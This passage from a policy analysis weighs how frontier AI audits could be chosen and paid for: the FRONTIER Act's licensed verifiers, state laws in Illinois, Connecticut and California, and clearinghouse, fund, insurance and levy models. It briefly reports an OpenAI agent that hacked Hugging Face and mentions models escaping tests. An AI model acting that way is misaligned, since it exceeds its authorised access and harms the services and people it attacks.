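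The bill addresses the conflict of interest with a severe penalty. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if they find that a model the IVO verified failed to reach an acceptable level of safety. The IVO can keep its license only by showing that it spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer was to blame for not making it.

As with the auditors in Gujarat, what matters is whether the likely penalty for leniency exceeds the fees lost through honesty. An IVO that loses its license loses all its clients, so the penalty depends on how many it has. Suppose it has *K* clients that pay equal fees for equally long. An honest, unfavorable report drives away one of them with probability *q*. A lenient report costs the IVO all *K* clients if the office finds out, which happens with probability *p*. Leniency pays when:

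*p* < *q* / *K*

If an unfavorable report has a 50% chance of losing the client, an IVO with five clients must face at least a 10% chance of being caught to stay honest. The minimum is 25% with two clients and 50% with one.

Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, expects it to cover only a "handful of companies", which is a problem for a market in regulators. If several IVOs compete for those companies, each will have one or two clients and little to lose beyond the client it is trying to please. A single IVO serving all of them would have a lot to lose, but the office would hesitate to revoke its license because nobody else could do the work. A large fine on IVOs would help, but the section on IVOs has fines only for developers.

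The chance of detecting a lenient report depends on how often somebody checks. The office can order an extra assessment at any time to test an IVO's findings, without waiting for a disaster. Suppose it has a second IVO repeat one assessment in five, as in Gujarat, and the second IVO catches half of the lenient reports it reviews. The chance of detection is then 10%, which would be just enough to deter an IVO with five clients but not one with two.

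The second IVO would also compete with the first. It might judge the first IVO's work too harshly in order to win the client, or too leniently because the first IVO could be checking its work the next year. The office would need staff who could tell whether a review was fair, or it would come to depend on the IVOs as the FAA came to depend on Boeing.

The office would also have to carry out its threat. Gujarat's pollution board could disqualify dishonest auditors too, but it barely read their reports.

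The exception for an IVO that gave a warning gives the IVO a good reason to report weaknesses, which fees discourage it from doing. But it also rewards an IVO for listing every weakness it can imagine, in case one matters later. The developer wouldn't mind much, since it can ignore the list, and readers would struggle to find the serious warnings in it.

The families of people killed in a catastrophe could rarely add to the penalty by suing. The bill protects a licensed IVO from lawsuits over such losses unless its willful misconduct caused a death or serious injury, and an IVO that followed the rules can't be guilty of willful misconduct. Without this protection, small evaluators might not apply for a license, because one lawsuit could bankrupt them. But the protection also means that an IVO would risk very little beyond its license and reputation, unlike under the proposals for mandatory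 insurance.

The bill would require the head of the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and what threatens their independence.

### What the companies wanted

The main promoter of IVOs is Fathom, an advocacy group that spent two years developing the model. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares several plans from late May and June 2026. Fathom wants IVOs to succeed, so its praise and criticism reflect that, but the comparison is useful because the plans differ on the questions that matter most:

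| | Who sets the standard? | Who hires the verifier? | Can the government stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, but only for audit methods | The developer | No, it can only advise |
| Anthropic's framework | CAISI decides what is safe enough | Unclear, but with safeguards against shopping for a lenient evaluator | Yes, if outside assessors find an unacceptable risk |
| The Great American AI Act draft | CAISI decides what is safe enough | Unclear; CAISI would license the IVOs | Attorneys general could ask a court to |
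| The FRONTIER Act | The Under Secretary sets minimum rules and approves the IVOs' methods | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The Commerce Secretary could in an emergency |

OpenAI's distinction between methods and outcomes matters because, if CAISI sets only the methods, the company can still decide how much danger it will accept, even after a perfect audit. Anthropic's plan would take that decision away from the company. It also includes pooled funding to help increase the supply of evaluators.

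Fathom called OpenAI's plan the weakest because it would let developers retain their own auditors, without government licenses or rules on financial independence. The FRONTIER Act adds both but still lets developers hire their auditors. OpenAI now supports the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). OpenAI would accept stronger emergency powers than it had proposed, and in return it would get one national standard and still choose its own IVO.

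Fathom, the main promoter of licensed private verifiers, thinks verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harms. It also thinks a competitive market "fits the voluntary tier more naturally than the mandatory one". The FRONTIER Act deals only with catastrophic risks, so Congress would first use competition in the area where Fathom has doubts about it.

Evaluators have interests too. In *Schellman CEO*, published in Fortune, Desai (2026) argued that a separate White House accord on AI had a "giant loophole" in its independent assessments and asked who audits the auditors. The question is fair, but Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from a rule that only accredited firms can do the work.

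Licensing also gives officials power over evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has funded much work on AI safety. An evaluator's beliefs can bias its work even if it takes no fees. But the bill's requirement of independence from the AI industry is vague, and an administration that disliked an evaluator's politics could use it as an excuse to refuse a license. The Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary who decides on licenses, and the Commerce Department dropped Collin Burns as CAISI's director.

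### Illinois, Connecticut and California

Illinois has the strictest of the new state laws. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires major frontier developers to have an independent third party audit them every year, starting in 2028. This requirement is the closest state equivalent to the yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act.

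Connecticut authorized a voluntary pilot in May. The state sets the safety outcomes, independent experts check whether a product achieves them, and a company that passes can tell its customers. This is close to Hadfield's idea, and it is an inexpensive way to find out whether the outcomes can be measured. But a voluntary program attracts companies that expect to pass, so a high pass rate would be weak evidence about the industry as a whole. Virginia has only ordered a study of this approach.

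California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two AI bills into law on September 9, 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists SB 813 as Chapter 179 of the year's statutes. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to certify IVOs, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

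Fathom sponsored SB 813. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have made IVOs a higher class of auditor. Ordinary auditors would have checked whether a system obeyed California law, and IVOs whether it went well beyond that. AB 1405 began as a way to regulate auditors working under any California law. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of the bill's first year, describes the bill as an enrollment process with minimum standards.

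A registry may be more useful at first than a new kind of regulator. If auditors have to register to work, the state can find out who they are and remove the bad ones. Illinois will need auditors in 2028, around the time California has to finish certifying its first IVOs, so the two states may rely on the same small group of auditors.

Neither California law seems to require a frontier developer to hire a third party. Two months after they were signed, the governor's office presented mandatory third-party oversight as a new recommendation.

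### California's November report

Newsom had ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws in September. Four experts advised on it, including Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. Their advice went into a report that the Government Operations Agency released on November 18. Its recommendations, as summarized in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would go further than the FRONTIER Act in several ways:

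- The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies.
- Companies would need independent testing and verification while they train and develop a model, as well as after release.
- The state could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency.
- The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

The next day, the California governor's office published *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of only favorable reactions. In it, Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, noted that the report called for mandatory embedded evaluators and for state power to require corrective action. Under these proposals, a developer couldn't turn the evaluators away or ignore what they found.

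AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes frontier AI auditing, welcomed a recommendation to classify any company that spends heavily on research as a large developer, whatever its revenue. That would cover a company with a $20 billion secret model and no sales. AVERI also agreed that the first priority of IVOs should be to monitor steps toward recursive self-improvement.

Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI found it encouraging that the report deliberately leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays the IVOs. This avoids locking in a bad answer, but a legislature under pressure to act quickly will be tempted to let developers choose the IVOs, since that requires no new fund and no new system for assigning work.

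METR's investigation of the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web. OpenAI provided them for free, and METR did its analysis with a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. An evaluator that stayed all year instead of six days would need far more computing, ideally including models from a different developer, and someone would have to pay for it.

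The FRONTIER Act gives IVOs enough access to work inside a company but doesn't require them to. It also requires only one report every six months, whereas Charnock and colleagues recommend one every three months for embedded evaluators.

### Three ways to get it wrong

Civil society groups disagree about how much private verification can do. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, supports outside assessment in principle. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), CDT says it could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more expertise. But CDT also warns that it is notoriously hard to build tests that measure what assessors want to measure.

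The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT)'s *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes three ways a third-party assessment system could fail. It could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than it protects people. CDT gives the example of a 2021 New York City law on AI hiring tools, which requires audits but appears too narrow in scope to change what employers do.

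The FRONTIER Act targets the causes of risk fairly well, with the revenue threshold as the main exception. IVOs would examine how a company governs itself and uses its models internally, which ordinary pre-release tests don't cover.

The FRONTIER Act covers everyday harms poorly, and its sponsors didn't intend it to cover them. A chatbot that gave one patient a fatal dose, or a hiring system that rejected thousands of applicants because of their race, would not meet the bill's definition of a catastrophe. There is a good argument for covering these harms in a separate law, because testing for them takes different skills and an IVO with a long list of duties might neglect bioweapons. But a politician who has voted for the FRONTIER Act may feel that AI audits need no further legislation.

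The third danger is harder to judge. The section on IVOs protects the verifier from lawsuits, but victims could still try to sue the developer. The developer would probably show the court a favorable report as evidence that it had been careful. A lenient report would then be worth more to the developer than the fee it paid, giving it an even stronger reason to look for a lenient IVO.

Miranda Bogen, who runs CDT's AI Governance Lab and used to lead responsible AI strategy at Meta, makes the more basic argument that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Gujarat's pollution board could cut off a factory's power, whereas under the FRONTIER Act a developer with a serious but not imminent problem would face bad publicity and perhaps a rule that the Under Secretary hadn't written yet.

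Bogen and two colleagues also warn about capture and "regulatory moats", rules that established companies can afford to follow more easily than newcomers can. The FRONTIER Act's size thresholds protect small developers from much of this. Small evaluators are less protected, since they would have to write an elaborate plan, prove their independence and wait for a license before earning anything.

### The next Congress

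The FRONTIER Act will expire with the current Congress at the start of January 2027 unless it passes in the few weeks left. If it expires, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats control. Both parties and OpenAI have already backed it, so it starts from a better position than most AI bills.

Democrats may want a tougher law. Representative Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, is promoting a bill to give the government the power to shut down frontier AI. Broadband Breakfast asks whether a Democratic House will combine audits with mandatory fixes when models fail, which would correct the biggest weakness in the FRONTIER Act. Any bill would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto.

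The hardest disagreement will probably be over state law. The bill's sponsors want a national audit standard to prevent what they call a patchwork of state rules, and developers have an obvious reason to agree. But Illinois has already passed a stronger audit requirement than Congress has, and California may soon go further. Newsom has asked for action on the November recommendations within 30 days. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with the legislature, starting in January, on standards, independent verification and shutdown powers. A federal law that overrode these state measures would have to be strong enough to justify losing them.

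The system would also take a long time to start. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules but no deadline for issuing the first license, and developers wouldn't have to hire an IVO until a year after the first license was issued. If the bill became law in July 2027 and the first license followed in the spring of 2028, the first mandatory assessment might not begin until the spring of 2029, under a new president. An administration that disliked the idea could delay it indefinitely by rejecting every applicant as unqualified.

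## Proposals to stop developers choosing and paying their evaluators

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Their leaders had signed an accord with President Trump in September that calls for an independent auditor or evaluator to check whether each company's safety controls work. The accord creates no new legal requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have no deadline for finishing the audits.

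Under the accord, each company will hire its own auditor. Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore hire the firm that helped design its controls. The FRONTIER Act would license the verifiers but still let developers choose among them. Four other proposals would stop developers from choosing their evaluators, paying them, or both.

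### A federal clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists proposed its clearinghouse in September 2026. It would work like this:

1. A federal body sets minimum standards for AI auditors, accredits those that meet them and oversees their work.
2. Developers that opt in pay fees, which finance the auditors.
3. The clearinghouse assigns an auditor to each audit.

As in the Gujarat experiment, an auditor couldn't win the next job by pleasing the client. But the opt-in fee would give the clearinghouse itself a reason to please developers. Suppose six developers each pay $20 million a year. If one leaves after a harsh report, the clearinghouse loses a sixth of its income, and the others may follow. Its staff would know this when deciding how strict to make the standards. The developer with the most worrying model would also have the most reason to leave, or never to join.

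An opt-in fee can probably pay for routine audits of willing companies, but it is a poor way to fund scrutiny they would rather avoid. Developers could commit to several years of fees in advance, so that they would save nothing by leaving early. Federal agencies could also refuse to buy AI from companies outside the system, although the fee would then not really be voluntary.

Officials could influence the clearinghouse too. The Federation expects federal agencies to become more partisan, yet a federal body would decide who is accredited and who audits whom. An administration could choose a lenient or hostile auditor for a company depending on whether it was on good terms with that company. Choosing auditors at random from the accredited firms would leave less room for this, if there were enough firms.

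There may not be enough qualified evaluators. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), and they would all compete for the same people. Few firms would qualify if accreditation required experience with frontier models. Accepting general auditing experience instead would fill the list of accredited firms with ones that can check records but can't red-team a model.

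The Federation wants stable funding to attract new auditors, but this would take a few years to help. In the meantime, the clearinghouse could assign a technical evaluator and an ordinary auditor to work together. Desai describes a similar commercial product from the accountants' association AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). It combines a standard security audit with quarterly tests of AI agents.

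### A common fund

Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund in Tech Policy Press in July 2025. They modeled it on steam boiler inspection in Germany. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners formed an association to inspect and insure boilers. It was the first of the TÜV inspection organizations, which now also certify cars and medical devices.

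Frontier developers would pay perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into the fund. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, and move each one to a different company after a set period. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that a top company would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million, so six such companies would contribute $60 million to $300 million in total.

Deep access is expensive. Computing for one embedded evaluator would cost about $24 million a year at the rate of METR's six-day Hugging Face investigation. The smaller total would cover two such evaluators, with little left for salaries, unless developers also supplied the computing for free.

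Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. An independent nonprofit, rather than the Forum, would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, much as the Meridian Institute at first ran the Forum's existing AI Safety Fund.

This is about as independent as an industry-backed fund can get, but a forum that brings in an administrator may also be able to replace that administrator. Developers would also help write the rules on who qualifies as an evaluator. They could exclude a tough evaluator by requiring security measures it couldn't afford, without mentioning its findings. The fund would be safer if its charter fixed contributions for several years and gave the Forum no vote after launch.

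A developer could still refuse to join, perhaps because of a bad report but rarely because of the fee, which is small. Koivula and Tlaie want evaluators to have a protected way to report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate. But a voluntary fund's strongest sanction is expulsion, which a company trying to escape scrutiny might welcome.

The fund could help increase the supply of evaluators. A fund serving the whole industry has reason to train people, whereas a single developer has little, since they may go on to work for its rivals. But the fund's independence rules would disqualify some of the best candidates because, as Koivula and Tlaie note, people who leave AI companies often keep shares they can't sell for some time.

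### Insurers that pay for their mistakes

Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, would have insurers do the work of licensed verifiers. Gabriel Weil is a law professor at the University of Houston and a senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, which republished the essay. His plan has five steps:

1. The government requires frontier developers to carry a minimum amount of liability insurance and checks that insurers can pay.
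2. Each developer chooses an insurer.
3. The insurer assesses the developer, using its own specialists or an outside evaluator, and sets a premium.
4. The insurer keeps monitoring the developer and can make further coverage conditional on fixing problems.
5. If the developer is liable for harm, the insurer pays, up to the policy's limit.

The developer can still shop around for an insurer, and its premiums still pay for the assessment. But the evaluator works for the insurer, which loses money if the assessment is too lenient. Suppose a policy covers $1 billion and the evaluator estimates a 1% chance of a full claim each year, when the real chance is 5%. The insurer will expect to pay out an average of $10 million a year when the true average is $50 million, so it will charge far too little.

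Underwriters Laboratories, which supporters of private verification often cite, began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who would have to pay if electrical wiring burned buildings down. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, and Weil thinks that works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it could hurt. An AI model, by contrast, can do a lot of damage to people who never used it.

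Insurers have a financial reason to care about safety only if developers are liable for the harm. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Weil and Arnold, 2025) made this point to a group advising California on AI policy. An insurer can also save money by defeating claims instead of preventing accidents. After some cyberattacks, lawyers supplied by insurers have stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, because a written report could be evidence of negligence. An AI insurer might restrict an evaluator's report for the same reason unless the law required disclosure.

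### Losses larger than the policy

The same $1 billion policy gives the insurer almost no reason to worry about a catastrophe. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing $100 billion in damage, the expected loss is $100 million a year. The insurer's share is only $1 million, because its liability stops at $1 billion, so the premium would reflect about 1% of the expected loss.

Raising the limit would help only until the insurer ran out of money. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and no group of private insurers could pay that. A developer likewise has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond what it can pay, and its victims bear the rest, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025).

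Weil accepts that private insurance can't cover the most extreme risks, and suggests several additions. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones. The government would monitor the risks that premiums don't reflect. Frontier developers could share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do after a reactor accident. Courts could award punitive damages after a near miss, based on the disaster that almost happened.

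Sharing the cost of a disaster would give Anthropic a reason to want strict audits of OpenAI, and vice versa. But after a large enough disaster, the companies might all be unable to pay, and there might be no functioning court.

Weil also argues that preventing ordinary losses reduces catastrophic risk, because both require good security, containment and monitoring. This is convincing for a model that escapes from a test but less so for biological weapons, because an insurer that has never paid a claim for a biological attack would save money by skipping the expensive uplift study.

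Catastrophe bonds could add some money. Investors put up cash and earn a high return, but lose the cash if a specified disaster happens. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) estimates that five developers paying $10 million a year each could support $350 million to $500 million in coverage at first. Returns would depend partly on an independent safety rating, so the bonds would also require honest evaluators.

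Deciding when to pay out is harder. Waiting for a court ruling is slow, but an automatic trigger only works if someone defines in advance what counts as an AI disaster.

### Insurers are backing away

Weil's plan would require developers to buy insurance that is barely available. By April 2026, state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed excluding claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Insurers do not have to use approved exclusions, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own.

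These exclusions mostly affect ordinary businesses that use AI, whereas developers can't buy enough coverage. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. Specialist AI policies for other companies have limits of $25 million to $50 million.

CSIS describes two reasons for the retreat that would also affect mandatory coverage. Insurers can't see how their customers use AI or whether their safeguards work. Unlike most warehouse fires, AI losses could also happen together, because one defect in a popular model could harm thousands of companies at once.

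Supporters think insurers can overcome these problems. Trout (2026) argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that every new risk lacks historical data, and that testers can attack an AI system far more cheaply than a nuclear plant. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident every 400 years of reactor operation, which proved much closer to the truth than a government report's estimate of one every 20,000. With 100 reactors, the insurers' estimate means one incident every four years, while the government's means one every 200.

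Trout adds that even crude insurance pricing can help. A premium based only on a developer's size and activity wouldn't reward careful companies, but it would make rapid expansion more expensive. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, although he did the research before joining.

Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. CSIS cites a study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage, and that their security requirements were shallow and poorly enforced. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* argues that insurers want AI to spread because it opens a new market for them. That gives them good reason to learn about the risks, but an insurer trying to win customers early might also charge too little.

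Under a strict law, a developer that no insurer would cover could not operate. Weil thinks an unaffordable premium would mean the system was working as intended. But if insurers refused to cover any developer, the law would ban frontier AI without a vote in Congress to do so, and lawmakers would be under enormous pressure to waive the requirement. Developers might also insure themselves through subsidiaries, which would defeat the law's purpose.

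Trout prefers a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that the developers would own together. Each member would lose money if another caused a disaster, so it would have a stronger reason to demand honest audits than a member of the common fund. If that failed, the government could make insurers offer coverage through a joint company.

Neither arrangement would create more evaluators. Insurers would hire from the same small group as everyone else, and might draw evaluators away from public institutes by paying more.

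### A compulsory levy

The government could instead charge every frontier developer a fee and give the money to a public body, which would test models itself or hire evaluators. A developer couldn't avoid the fee by opting out, and its payment wouldn't depend on the test results.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which gets most of its money from such a fee, has a budget about 24 times the size of CAISI's. But its fee pays only for supervising auditors, whereas an AI levy would also need to pay for the audits.

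Companies can't withhold the board's funding, but pressure can still reach it through the SEC, which controls its membership, budget and rules. In January 2026 the SEC named four new members, including a chair who had spent 40 years at Ernst & Young, one of the Big Four firms the board inspects. Gunder describes the appointments as a shift toward industry-friendly priorities.

The board's inspections have also found far fewer deficiencies at the Big Four. The improvement between 2024 and 2025 had a 1 in 14,000 chance of being random, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). Better audits or gentler inspections could explain it, and outsiders can't easily tell which. There is little reason to think the board's new members caused it, since they joined only in 2026.

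Congress could set the AI levy by a formula, such as a share of spending on AI development, and let the public body keep the money without a yearly vote. This would protect the body from a sudden budget cut, though not from a president who replaced its leaders. Steady income would also let it train evaluators for several years before it needed them. The body would still need a legal right to test models, since a developer could pay the levy and refuse to share anything.

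### One audit under four systems

An imagined company plans to release a model on March 1. An evaluator finds that a patient attacker can get past its safeguards against hacking in about a day, and recommends a two-month delay that would cost the company $400 million. The four systems would handle the audit as follows, assuming the simplest version of each:

| | Clearinghouse | Common fund | Mandatory insurance | Levy |
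|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The clearinghouse | The fund | The insurer, which the developer chooses | A public body |
| Who pays? | Developers that opt in | Developers that contribute | The insurer, from the developer's premiums | All frontier developers, by law |
| Who sees the report? | The developer and presumably the clearinghouse | The developer and presumably the fund | The insurer and presumably the developer; others if the law requires disclosure | The public body and the developer; others if the law requires publication |
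| What if the developer refuses? | It stays outside | It stays outside | It breaks the law | It breaks the law by not paying; access needs a separate law |
| What remains open to pressure? | Fees, accreditation and assignments | Contributions, eligibility rules and access | The choice of insurer, the premium and the handling of claims | Appointments, the size of the levy and publication |

Under the clearinghouse, the evaluator keeps its fee and its chance of future work. The company can't fire the evaluator, so it complains to the clearinghouse, asks friendly officials to intervene and threatens to leave the system. Even if the clearinghouse resists this pressure, the company can still release the model on March 1.

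The common fund also pays the evaluator regardless of what it finds. But the company can still lobby the other contributors for stricter rules on who qualifies as an evaluator, or give the next evaluator less access. The other contributors might object, because a scandal would hurt them too, but they may have similar problems with their own models.

The insurer takes the finding seriously because it has $1 billion at stake. It raises its estimate of the chance of a full claim from 1% to 4% a year, which adds $30 million to its expected annual losses, or $5 million over two months. If it only passes that cost on to the company, the company will pay the $5 million and release the model on time. To delay the release, the insurer has to refuse coverage until the company fixes the safeguards, and the company may then look for another insurer.

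Under the levy, the company can't threaten anyone's income by leaving. Instead, it argues to ministers or White House officials that the delay would help foreign competitors, and those officials may tell the public body to keep the report secret. A duty to publish would make that harder. Even with that duty, the company releases the model on March 1 unless someone has the legal power to stop it.
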